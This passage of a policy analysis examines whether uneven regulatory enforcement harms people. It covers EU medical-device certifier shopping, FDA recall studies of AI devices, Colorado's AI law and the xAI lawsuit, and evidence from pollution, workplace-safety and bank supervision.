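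Undercover journalists showed that some certifiers were far less careful than that. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a Chinese company and a metal hip implant with the same faults as one that had already harmed patients. A Slovak notified body was prepared to certify the implant. The Dutch journalist Jet Schouten later put together a file presenting netting for mandarin oranges as a pelvic mesh, and certifiers responded encouragingly. Because the journalists were deliberately searching for a lenient certifier, these tests prove that a maker could find one but not how many makers went looking.

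The PIP breast implant scandal, often cited beside them, is weaker evidence of shopping. PIP was a French company that filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Around 300,000 women, possibly more, received its implants in dozens of countries before the French authority stopped sales in 2010. Its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance and PIP's staff hid the evidence. TÜV never examined the implants or the purchasing records that would have revealed the fraud.

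A French court convicted PIP's founder, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. The well-known accounts don't establish that PIP chose a German certifier because it was lenient, and TÜV was a large and respected firm. The failure was weak inspection, which any maker could have exploited. The FDA inspected the factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent a warning letter about poor manufacturing, but European certification continued for another decade.

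### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

After the PIP breast implant scandal, the European Commission and national authorities began jointly inspecting notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices. Before 2013, each country designated and supervised its own, so a lenient national authority could let a lenient certifier serve all of Europe. Teams with experts from several countries could now see how a certifier worked and demand corrections. Some certifiers had to stop issuing certificates for a time, gave up part of their work or stopped certifying devices altogether.

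The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made joint assessment a condition of designation. It requires certifiers to visit factories unannounced at least once every five years. It also makes it harder for makers to shop among certifiers, because a maker can't apply to two for the same assessment at once and has to disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another certifier refused. In the calculation above, the second certifier would know that the first had refused the application.

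| Date | Approximate number of notified bodies for medical devices |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 80, under the old directives |
| 2017 | 60, under the old directives |
| May 2021 | 20, under the new regulation |
| 2025 | 50, under the new regulation |

Some certifiers merged, British ones lost their status after Brexit, and others may have decided that the new designation cost too much, so the fall doesn't show that all 60 were lax. The smaller new group isn't necessarily stricter, either. Sending it sham applications would be the obvious test, but no published study appears to have done so.

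The regulation affected software more than most products. Makers of many medical apps could certify themselves under the old rules, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment now generally needs a certificate from a notified body. These bodies therefore had much more work just as their number fell. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications under the regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Doctors warned that useful devices, especially for children, would disappear from the market. In 2023 the EU gave makers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to move older devices to the new system.

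The delay is bad for patients in two ways. Hospitals may wait years for better software, and older products stay on sale under certificates from the system that the reform was meant to replace. Manufacturers that don't want to wait can launch in America first, and trade associations say more companies now do so. The associations' members want lighter European rules, so this claim needs to be checked against independent figures.

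Europe has moved faster than the United States on at least one product. Prof Valmed, a decision-support tool that uses a language model to search medical guidelines and research, obtained a European certificate in 2025, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. It was the first product built on a large language model to be certified in the second-highest of Europe's four risk classes. At the time, the FDA had authorised no products built on such models. This is weak evidence that Europe is less strict, because American law may exclude a similar tool for doctors from review entirely.

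### German states and the AI Act

Certification is mostly a check before sale. In Germany the federal states do much of the checking afterwards, inspecting device makers and the hospitals that use their products. A joint office of the states designates and monitors notified bodies, while a federal institute, the BfArM, assesses reports of serious incidents. Since 2021 the BfArM has also been able to order safety measures itself, so action against a dangerous device no longer has to wait for the state where its maker is based.

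A hospital in Bremen is inspected by Bremen's inspectors and can't choose Bavaria's. A manufacturer could in theory choose a state with few inspectors, but it would still need a notified body's approval and still have to deal with the BfArM, so the incentive to move looks weak. Uneven protection is a more plausible risk, because each state decides how many inspectors it employs. Nobody appears to have compared device inspections across the states the way Gambato and colleagues compared data protection budgets.

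State inspectors matter most for software that a hospital builds for itself. EU law lets a health institution use its own device without review by a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital has to document its reasons and meet the general safety requirements, and it can't pass the device on to another institution. This is one of the few product rules that give the deployer a real choice of category. A hospital could buy a certified program to detect fractures, or build one and argue that the commercial versions don't suit its patients. A state inspector may be the only outsider who checks that argument.

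The AI Act also classes AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk, so their makers have to meet requirements on data and documentation, and hospitals have to arrange human oversight and keep logs. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where these duties would no longer apply directly, though the Commission could add AI requirements through device law. Supporters say this would spare makers two overlapping sets of rules. But device law mainly covers makers, so a hospital's duties under the Act could disappear unless lawmakers restored them. The proposal would also replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews, which would shorten the queue but make the quality of those reviews more important.

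### What recalls reveal about AI devices

The best recent evidence on AI medical devices comes from American records. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 to a registered clinical trial, and only 3 to a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival or serious illness. They found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some. Many other devices have had simpler tests, such as running the software on stored scans. Such a test can show that the software finds tumours, but not that patients live longer as a result.

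Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that makers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for the type of maker, medical specialty and period of clearance, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's figures.

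*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a similar pattern with more uncertainty. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, and makers had recalled 43 of them by then.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

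The threefold difference shrank once the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical radiology system with no earlier safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study (plausible range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges overlap almost completely. Hardware mattered more, with makers recalling 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone programs. Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI.

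Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A recall can be a software update that fixes a fault before anyone is hurt, and a careful company may issue more of them than a careless one. Large public companies probably sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. Reports of individual incidents are not much clearer. In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 FDA safety reports about AI devices. They judged about a quarter to be possibly related to the AI, and about a third had too little information to tell.

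Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was how people used them, which affected 12 devices. The FDA mainly oversees the maker, so whether a hospital deploying a device trains its staff properly depends largely on the hospital and on other authorities, which vary from state to state.

The recall studies are evidence of weak oversight rather than uneven oversight, because they compare devices with more and less testing under the same federal agency. If the FDA cleared too many untested products, patients in all fifty states would face the same risk, and more even enforcement wouldn't help them.

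Hwang and colleagues came closer to comparing strict and lenient systems in a 2016 *BMJ* study of 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27% of those that reached Europe first and 14% of those that reached the United States first. Europe's rules at the time required less proof of effectiveness, so the result reflects different rules as well as different enforcement. Makers may also have launched their riskier devices first in Europe because approval was easier there, which would be a form of arbitrage.

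A direct test of the European system would compare AI devices that different notified bodies certified under the same regulation. If makers normally recalled 5% of devices but recalled 10% of those certified by a lenient body, researchers would need about 430 devices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few notified bodies are likely to have certified that many AI devices, so researchers would have to group these bodies, perhaps by the severity of the faults that joint inspectors had found.

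## Whether governments weaken rules to attract or keep business

A European device maker can look for a lenient certifier, but an employer that dislikes its state's AI law usually can't choose a more lenient regulator. It can, however, press the state to change the law. If the state relaxed its law and other states did the same, deployers would get lenient oversight everywhere without moving.

### How the race is supposed to work

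A race to the bottom has four steps:

1. One state relaxes its AI rules, or keeps them and stops checking.
2. Employers move there, or convincingly say that they might.
3. Other states relax too, because they value the jobs and taxes more than the protection they give up.
4. No state has an advantage any more, so employers end up spread much as before and people everywhere have less protection.

Suppose two states each have employers worth 15 points to them in jobs and taxes, and strict enforcement prevents harm worth 10 points in each. If one state is laxer than the other, all the employers move there. Each state then gets these totals:

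| This state's choice | Other state is strict | Other state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 10 |
| Lax | 30 | 15 |

Each state gains 5 points by being lax, whatever the other does. Both are therefore lax and get 15 points each, although each would get 25 if both were strict.

The result changes if most employers would stay put. If a share *m* of them would move, a laxer state gains 15*m* points of business and loses 10 points of protection, so laxity is worthwhile only if *m* is above two-thirds. If half the harm falls on people in other states, or on applicants who never learn that software rejected them, officials may count only 5 of those 10 points, and laxity looks worthwhile once *m* is above one-third. Their decision depends more on their guess about *m* than on its true value, so employers who falsely threaten to leave can still persuade them to be laxer.

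Economists and lawyers disagree about how often states face this trap. Revesz (1992), in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition*, cited economic models in which competing states choose the standards a well-informed national government would choose. The models assume that states are small, can tax business freely and bear all the harm themselves. He also warned that states barred from competing on pollution rules would compete on something else, such as taxes.

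Only a small share of businesses would probably move to avoid a law like Colorado's, because it protects residents wherever the employer has its head office. The share is larger for robotaxi tests, and Arizona's governor openly used light rules to attract Uber.

### When strict rules spread instead

Competition can also push standards up, because companies that already meet strict rules in one market may support them elsewhere. *Trading Up* (Vogel, 1995) calls this the "California effect", after the state's rules on car exhaust. Federal law lets California set stricter standards than the rest of the country, and since 1977 it has let other states copy them. German carmakers that had already built cleaner cars for California supported stricter standards in Europe, where some of their rivals had not made the investment.

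*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) explains when companies adopt one jurisdiction's strict rules worldwide. The market must be too large to abandon, and its authorities must be able to enforce the rule. The rule must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and making one version of a product must be cheaper than making several.

California meets most of these conditions for AI hiring tools, but the last is doubtful because an employer can easily switch a tool off for some jobs, whereas a carmaker saves money by building one engine. A jurisdiction can also fail to meet the enforcement condition, as New York City did with its hiring law.

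### Evidence from pollution enforcement

US pollution laws are a good test because many states enforce the same federal rules with their own inspectors. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied state enforcement of federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. He asked whether a state's enforcement followed that of the states it competed with for investment. In simplified form, such a study estimates

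state's enforcement = *a* + *b* × (competitors' average enforcement) + other factors

If *b* were 0.5 and competitors cut their inspections by 20 per 100 plants, the state would cut its own by about 10. States might also increase inspections when their competitors do, so a positive *b* alone doesn't prove a race to the bottom. Konisky therefore checked whether states reacted mainly when they were stricter than their competitors, which is when they would fear losing business.

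He found that states responded when competitors enforced less strictly, as a race to the bottom predicts, but also when competitors enforced more strictly.

Other studies disagree about whether states push each other toward stricter or laxer regulation. In *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, Woods (2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface mining rules to their competitors' when their own was stricter, which fits a race to the bottom. In *Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) measured strictness by what companies spent on controlling pollution, and found that strict neighbours made a state stricter while lax ones had little effect.

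These methods can make a shared cause look like competition. If the federal environment agency tells every state to inspect more factories, enforcement rises in all of them at once. States may also copy a neighbour because its approach works. Officials' own accounts help distinguish competition from these other explanations. In Engel's (1997) survey for *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, many state officials said that worry about losing industry affected environmental decisions in their states.

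Governments have some reason to worry that strict rules deter business, especially new investment. Counties that fail federal air quality standards must impose tougher requirements on new plants. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson (2000), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, found that this reduced the number of new plants in the polluting industries they studied by 26–45%.

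Companies with plants in several states can also shift production without building new ones. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, studied California's carbon market, which began charging large plants for their emissions in 2013. They compared changes in emissions at plants owned by companies the market affected with changes at other companies' plants. Affected companies that were short of money moved output and emissions from California to underused plants they already owned in other states, and their total emissions rose. Those with easier access to finance did not shift.

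These findings apply only partly to AI. A factory can leave California's carbon market by producing elsewhere, but moving an office doesn't exempt an employer from a law that protects local applicants. States should therefore have less reason to compete for business by weakening AI hiring laws. But the pollution laws have federal minimum standards, and a federal agency can step in when a state neglects them. AI in hiring has no comparable federal minimum, so states that did compete could weaken their rules further.

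### Colorado's 2024 act

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first general state law on the use of AI in important decisions. Its main requirement was reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race or sex. An employer that scored applicants with AI would also have needed a written risk policy and regular assessments of the tool's effects.

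When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he said it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In his signing letter, he also expressed concern for the state's technology industry and called for a national approach. EPIC, a privacy campaign group that opposed weakening the act, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that in 2025 he supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was among 40 attorneys general who opposed the ban.

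The act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to amend it in the regular 2025 session and again in a special session that Polis called that August. They agreed only to postpone it to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

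### The xAI lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, making six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that the act violated free speech by making developers change their systems' output to fit the state's views. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

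The federal government joined the case on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because companies would have to consider race and sex to prevent unintended disparities. It was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had directed the department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome.

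Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement without considering whether the law was constitutional, though some reports described this as a court blocking the law. Weiser had agreed to the pause, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described him as already sceptical of the act.

### What the replacement kept and dropped

Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. It passed both houses by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 act would have taken effect.

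| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's checks | Risk policy, impact assessments and reviews | None |
| Notice before a decision | Includes the purpose of the system and the right to opt out of profiling | Says that the deployer uses the tool and how to learn more; a prominent public notice is enough |
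| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons, the AI's contribution and the sources of the data | Plain description of the decision and the tool's role within thirty days, with more on request |
| Correcting data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
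| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |
| Fixing a breach | Defence for companies that found and fixed it themselves and followed a recognised risk framework | Sixty days after a notice, until 2030, unless the breach was knowing or repeated |
| Start | 30 June 2026, after one delay | 1 January 2027 |

The maximum penalty is the same because it comes from Colorado's general consumer protection law.

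Some changes broadened the law. The 2024 act covered systems that infer how to produce their outputs, while the new one covers any technology that processes personal data to help make a decision, if its output materially influences the result. Arnold & Porter points out that this can include conventional scoring tools that aren't sold as AI. The new act also voids contracts that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination.

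The most important loss for applicants is the 2024 act's testing requirement, which would have made employers look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the 2026 act, a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination, ask for information and use existing discrimination law. Patients have even less protection, because the Colorado General Assembly exempted most healthcare providers except in their decisions about jobs. A Denver clinic that ranks patients with software mainly has to give them a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

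The act will at least make enforcement easier to measure. From January 2028, the attorney general must report annually how many cases the office filed and completed, how many companies got time to fix a breach, and how many then failed to fix it. That requirement expires with the cure period in 2030, so it may produce only two reports.

### A law in force without enforcement

Weiser's office published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. The act requires the office to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, and it appears not to have published any by early December.

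Technology companies, banks and others asked for more time to comply with Colorado's AI rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups pressed for stronger rules.

The attorney general's office has offered companies some leniency, saying it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or a binding version of the promise, objecting that a policy statement doesn't bind later decisions. Attorney General Weiser's term ends in January 2027, days after the law takes effect, so his successor will decide what counts as egregious.

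The April court order could delay enforcement for longer than any of this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement law enacted in the 2026 session. xAI has 28 days after final adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general can't investigate or act on violations, by xAI or anyone else, until 14 days after the court decides that request. Davis Wright Tremaine put xAI's deadline at 11 June, but the order counts the 28 days from the rules' final adoption. The court record showed no such request by mid-November.

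If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI has until 28 January to file. If the judge then rules on 1 June, the state can't pursue anything that happened up to 15 June. Unless the court changes the order, a deployer that ignored the new duties for the first five and a half months would face no state penalty for that period, although applicants could still sue under older discrimination laws.

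Federal objections continue. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems, in which it acknowledged Colorado's changes but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC argues that liability for discrimination pressures developers to alter their systems' outputs, which could make those outputs deceptive under federal law. It therefore suggested that federal law might displace Colorado's. It took comments until 31 July. A policy statement can't strike down a state law, so a court would have to decide whether the FTC is right.

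### Why Colorado changed course

Federal pressure probably strengthened the case for repeal and encouraged the pause in enforcement, but it can't have started Colorado's retreat. It is the most visible explanation because the repeal came three weeks after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. However, Colorado had been trying to amend the act since before the executive order, and the working group was already negotiating when xAI sued. The approaching start date of 30 June would also have forced a decision that spring.

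Industry lobbying fits the whole period better. Companies criticised the act from the beginning, and most of what they considered burdensome is gone. But McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* notes that some consumer advocates had also criticised the 2024 act, and hospitals and school districts helped negotiate its replacement.

Some observers think Colorado was repairing its law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people. Senator Robert Rodriguez's sponsorship of both the 2024 act and its replacement supports this view. But clearer definitions would have been enough to fix bad drafting, and the replacement also removed the duty to look for discrimination, which changed the law's purpose.

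Competition with other states is the hardest explanation to test. Polis's concern about Colorado's technology industry is some evidence for it. Other states also chose lighter rules. Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill in March 2025 and called it "burdensome", Utah narrowed its law that year, and Texas legislators dropped much of their original proposal. Competition would produce this pattern, but so would the same companies lobbying in every state. There are too few states for a test like Konisky's. Better evidence would be records of officials comparing Colorado's rules with those of Utah or Texas, or discussing particular employers that might leave.

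On the public record, industry opposition and a governor who never liked the act explain more of the outcome than rivalry with other states does. Industry opposition and interstate rivalry can overlap, since a company lobbies more effectively if legislators believe it might leave. But the threat would have been weak, because a company that moved its head office would still have been subject to the act.

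### States that added rules in 2026

If states were racing to weaken AI rules in general, few should have been adding new ones. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including in Republican-led states, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Several became law:

- **Connecticut** barred employers from using an automated tool as a defence against a discrimination claim. Courts can take an employer's own testing for bias into account in its favour.
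- **Illinois** required developers of the most advanced models to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill passed almost unanimously.
- **Minnesota** banned AI tools that undress people in images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation.
- **Colorado** passed a law on chatbot safety in the same session in which it repealed the 2024 act.

A lawsuit doesn't have to end in a pause. xAI also sued in Minnesota, but in September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because the company had waited almost three months and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company appealed. Minnesota opposed xAI's request, while Colorado agreed to wait, though the comparison is rough because the laws are very different.

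Apart from Connecticut's, these laws mostly concern providers. Broad duties on ordinary deployers have had less success. Local politics may explain this better than fear of relocation, which should have made states more cautious with providers, since they can move more easily than hospitals or shops. A rule for developers of advanced models affects few companies in Illinois, whereas a duty to assess hiring software affects employers in every legislator's district.

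California is the largest exception. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, and neither those rules nor Colorado's are stricter in every respect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado has no size limit and includes nonprofits. California's rules apply only where a tool substantially replaces human judgment, but Colorado's also apply to tools that assist it.

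Where California's rules apply, they generally give people more rights than Colorado's do. A business must usually let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. However, an employer can avoid those rules by having a trained recruiter review each score, with real authority to reject it. An employer that did this everywhere would be following California's standard nationwide, but it would still have to notify applicants in Colorado.

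## Whether inconsistent enforcement makes people less safe

From January 2027, Colorado may be unable for some months to penalise employers who ignore its new AI law, while applicants in Illinois can already file a charge or sue. During those months, an applicant whom software wrongly rejects would have less protection in Colorado than in Illinois. But the cause is weak enforcement in Colorado, and the applicant there would be no safer if Illinois stopped enforcing its law too. The argument's fourth premise makes the stronger claim that people are less safe when enforcement is uneven than they would be if authorities spread the same amount of it evenly.

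### A two-state example

Suppose two states have the same AI law and the same number of deployers. Harm in each state is

harm = 100 / (1 + *e*)

where *e* is the amount of enforcement. With no enforcement, a state suffers 100 units of harm. The first unit of enforcement halves that to 50, but the second only brings it down to about 33. The two states can afford two units between them.

| Situation | Harm in state A | Harm in state B | Total |
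|---|---|---|---|
| One unit in each state | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Two units in A, none in B | 33 | 100 | 133 |
| The same, and half of A's deployers move to B | 17 | 150 | 167 |
| The same, but A forces a redesign that deployers use in both states | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| Half a unit in each state | 67 | 67 | 133 |

Shifting a unit of enforcement from B to A adds 50 units of harm in B and prevents only 17 in A, so total harm rises from 100 to 133. Halving enforcement in both states would raise it by the same amount. If half of A's deployers then move to B, three-quarters of all deployers operate where nobody checks them.

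Uneven enforcement makes people safer if A is strict enough to force a redesign and deployers find it easier to use one version everywhere. It can also help if small amounts of enforcement achieve nothing. Suppose harm stays at 100 in any state with less than 1.5 units of enforcement. One unit in each state leaves total harm at 200, while two units in A reduce it to 133. People in B get no benefit and could fairly object, even though total harm is lower.

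The example also assumes that both states face the same risk. When risks differ, uneven enforcement can reduce total harm. If A would suffer 400 units of harm without enforcement and B 100, one unit of enforcement in each state would leave a total of 250 units of harm. Dividing the same enforcement in proportion to risk, with 1.6 units in A and 0.4 in B, would leave about 225.

### Where each result applies

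Hiring software mostly fits the case in which nobody moves, because the laws protect local applicants. It is unknown whether the first unit of enforcement does the most good in hiring. It seems to in workplace safety, where several studies cited in Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* found that the first inspection has the greatest effect.

Deployers can move, as Uber did when it took its self-driving test cars to Arizona, but risk can also move while companies stay where they are. When a single European supervisor took over supervision of the largest banks from national authorities, it required them to hold more capital against the same loans. Haselmann, Singla and Vig found in *Supranational supervision* that particularly risky lending then shifted to smaller banks. A large employer could similarly shift risk by passing its screening of applicants to a small agency that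 nobody inspects.

The software that a robotaxi company shares between states fits the case of the redesign.

In the earlier calculation, a deployer complied only if its yearly chance of a sanction was above 8%. With that threshold, two states that each catch 5% of breaches would not get any deployer to comply, while a single state that catches 10% would get every deployer it covers to comply. Construction sites may be an example. Morantz found in *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization* that repeat inspections significantly reduced later violations only where federal inspectors did the work. Those inspectors seemed stricter than their state counterparts, but they may also differ in other ways.

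### When supervisors disappear

Some of the best evidence that weak enforcement does harm comes from an office move in 1983. The regional body that supervised savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders, also called thrifts) in Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervision staff resigned instead of relocating. Two field supervisors remained for almost 500 thrifts, and supervision took about two years to return to normal.

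*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered thrifts in the region with others under identical rules. The thrifts that had lost their supervisors increased their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of their assets. They also grew faster and used accounting gimmicks to inflate their reported capital. They became more likely to fail, and their failures cost taxpayers more. Commercial banks in the same region had a different supervisor and showed no such pattern, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation. Kandrac and Schlusche report that the extra risk-taking stopped after examiners arrived from other parts of the country. However, no other region had gained the supervisors that this one lost, so total supervision fell. The case is therefore evidence about weak enforcement, and does not show what uneven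 enforcement does when its average strength stays the same.

Research on workplace inspections leads to a similar conclusion. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparing inspected sites with uninspected ones can give highly inaccurate results, because inspectors don't usually choose sites at random. California chose some at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for random inspection but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

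The type of enforcement may matter as much as the amount. In Gray and Mendeloff's *Preventing construction deaths* (2023), states with more frequent inspections had lower death rates, and the link was especially clear for advisory visits. Higher average penalties were not linked to lower death rates. They call these results suggestive, because policies varied little over the period. If AI rules work the same way, Colorado's $20,000 maximum penalty will matter less than how often regulators check compliance.

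### Two supervisors for the same bank

The German study of data protection budgets compared different firms under different authorities. American banking allows a closer comparison, because two supervisors examine the same state-chartered bank under the same rules. One is the state's banking department, and the other is a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law, meant to spare banks two examinations in one year, led the supervisors of most smaller, healthy banks to take turns every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determines which supervisor comes next, so a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient one.

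Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, known as CAMELS after its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that both supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

| Banks that alternate between | Downgrades by federal / state supervisors | Upgrades by federal / state supervisors |
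|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and state | 73% / 27% | 35% / 65% |
| FDIC and state | 60% / 40% | 46% / 54% |
| All | 62% / 38% | 45% / 55% |

Federal supervisors downgraded banks about 1.6 times as often as state supervisors did, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as almost twice as frequently. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The difference was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

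Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made less profit under federal supervision, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some began adjusting their books in the six months before federal examiners arrived.

### Lenient ratings and failing banks

Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks to see whether the tougher supervisor was simply too tough. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money, and where troubled banks' assets sold at larger discounts. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later. This link remained after the researchers accounted for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much its supervisors disagreed in either direction.

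These links don't prove that leniency caused the trouble. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading would require assumptions about why the gap varies between states. Regulators define a problem bank as one rated 4 or 5, so a strict examiner partly creates the outcome that the study predicts. Failures and discounts don't have that flaw, but the study compares them only across states, where a bad local economy could produce both lenient supervisors and failing banks.

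The study's own findings make that alternative plausible. It considered three explanations for state leniency:

- **Concern for the local economy.** This had the strongest support. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% wider. State officials may hesitate to press a bank when that could cost local jobs and loans.
- **Lack of resources.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the budget relative to bank assets made no clear difference.
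- **Corruption.** Agarwal and colleagues found no support for it. States whose examiners more often went on to jobs in finance were stricter, which is the opposite of what a "revolving door" would predict.

Before the rotation began, federal and state supervisors oversaw these banks at the same time. After the supervisors started to alternate, the banks' ratings became more lenient relative to those of similar banks outside the system. This suggests that dividing oversight can weaken it, but the change also made federal examinations less frequent, so the comparison does not separate the effects of uneven enforcement from those of weaker enforcement.

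### The state supervisors' reply

The states' professional association, CSBS (2012), objected in a letter that an early draft of the study misunderstood how examinations work. It said that state and federal examiners share their findings, often attend the same meetings and usually agree on a rating in joint examinations, whichever agency leads. It added that a bank's condition can change between visits.

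Neither point explains the pattern well. Coordination should bring ratings closer together, and Agarwal and colleagues got the same results when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which have joint examinations. Changing conditions should sometimes make the state examiner harsher. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told Rehm in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that it was "not clear why it should systematically show in only one direction" over 15 years.

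CSBS was more convincing when it rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct. Examiners have to judge a bank's managers and its local market, and they can often get a problem fixed without a downgrade. The association also pointed out that federal supervisors oversaw the largest banks to need government rescue and had never classed any of them as a "problem". A federal supervisor that is strict with a small state bank can still be lenient with a very large one.

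The letter called it insulting and unsupported to claim that banks had "captured" their state supervisors. In the January 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues had offered capture as a partial explanation but admitted that their evidence was far from conclusive. They dropped that explanation from later versions, including the one published in 2014.

California's banking commissioner complained to Rehm that the paper was biased because two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve System. Seru replied that the team needed colleagues with access to confidential ratings and that the Fed had not influenced the paper. He also said that dual supervision might still be worth keeping if somebody measured its benefits and found them greater than its costs.

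### Stricter inspectors and safer workplaces

Evidence from construction supports the association's warning against equating strictness with safety. Twenty-one states enforce workplace safety rules themselves, while federal inspectors enforce nearly identical rules in the others. Morantz found that state inspectors typically cited fewer violations and collected lower fines per violation. If stricter enforcement made workers safer, construction workers in those 21 states should have been less safe.

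States that run their own workplace safety programmes had more nonfatal injuries but fewer deaths than states under federal inspection. Morantz suggests that employers under federal inspection may hide more of their nonfatal injuries, which would make the stricter system look better than it is, or that each style of enforcement may be better at preventing a different kind of accident. State programmes tend to make more advisory visits, which would fit Gray and Mendeloff's finding, but neither study establishes which explanation is right. A state that fines deployers less over AI may likewise be neglecting its job, or it may be preventing harm in ways that don't result in fines.

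### How far the banking study applies to AI

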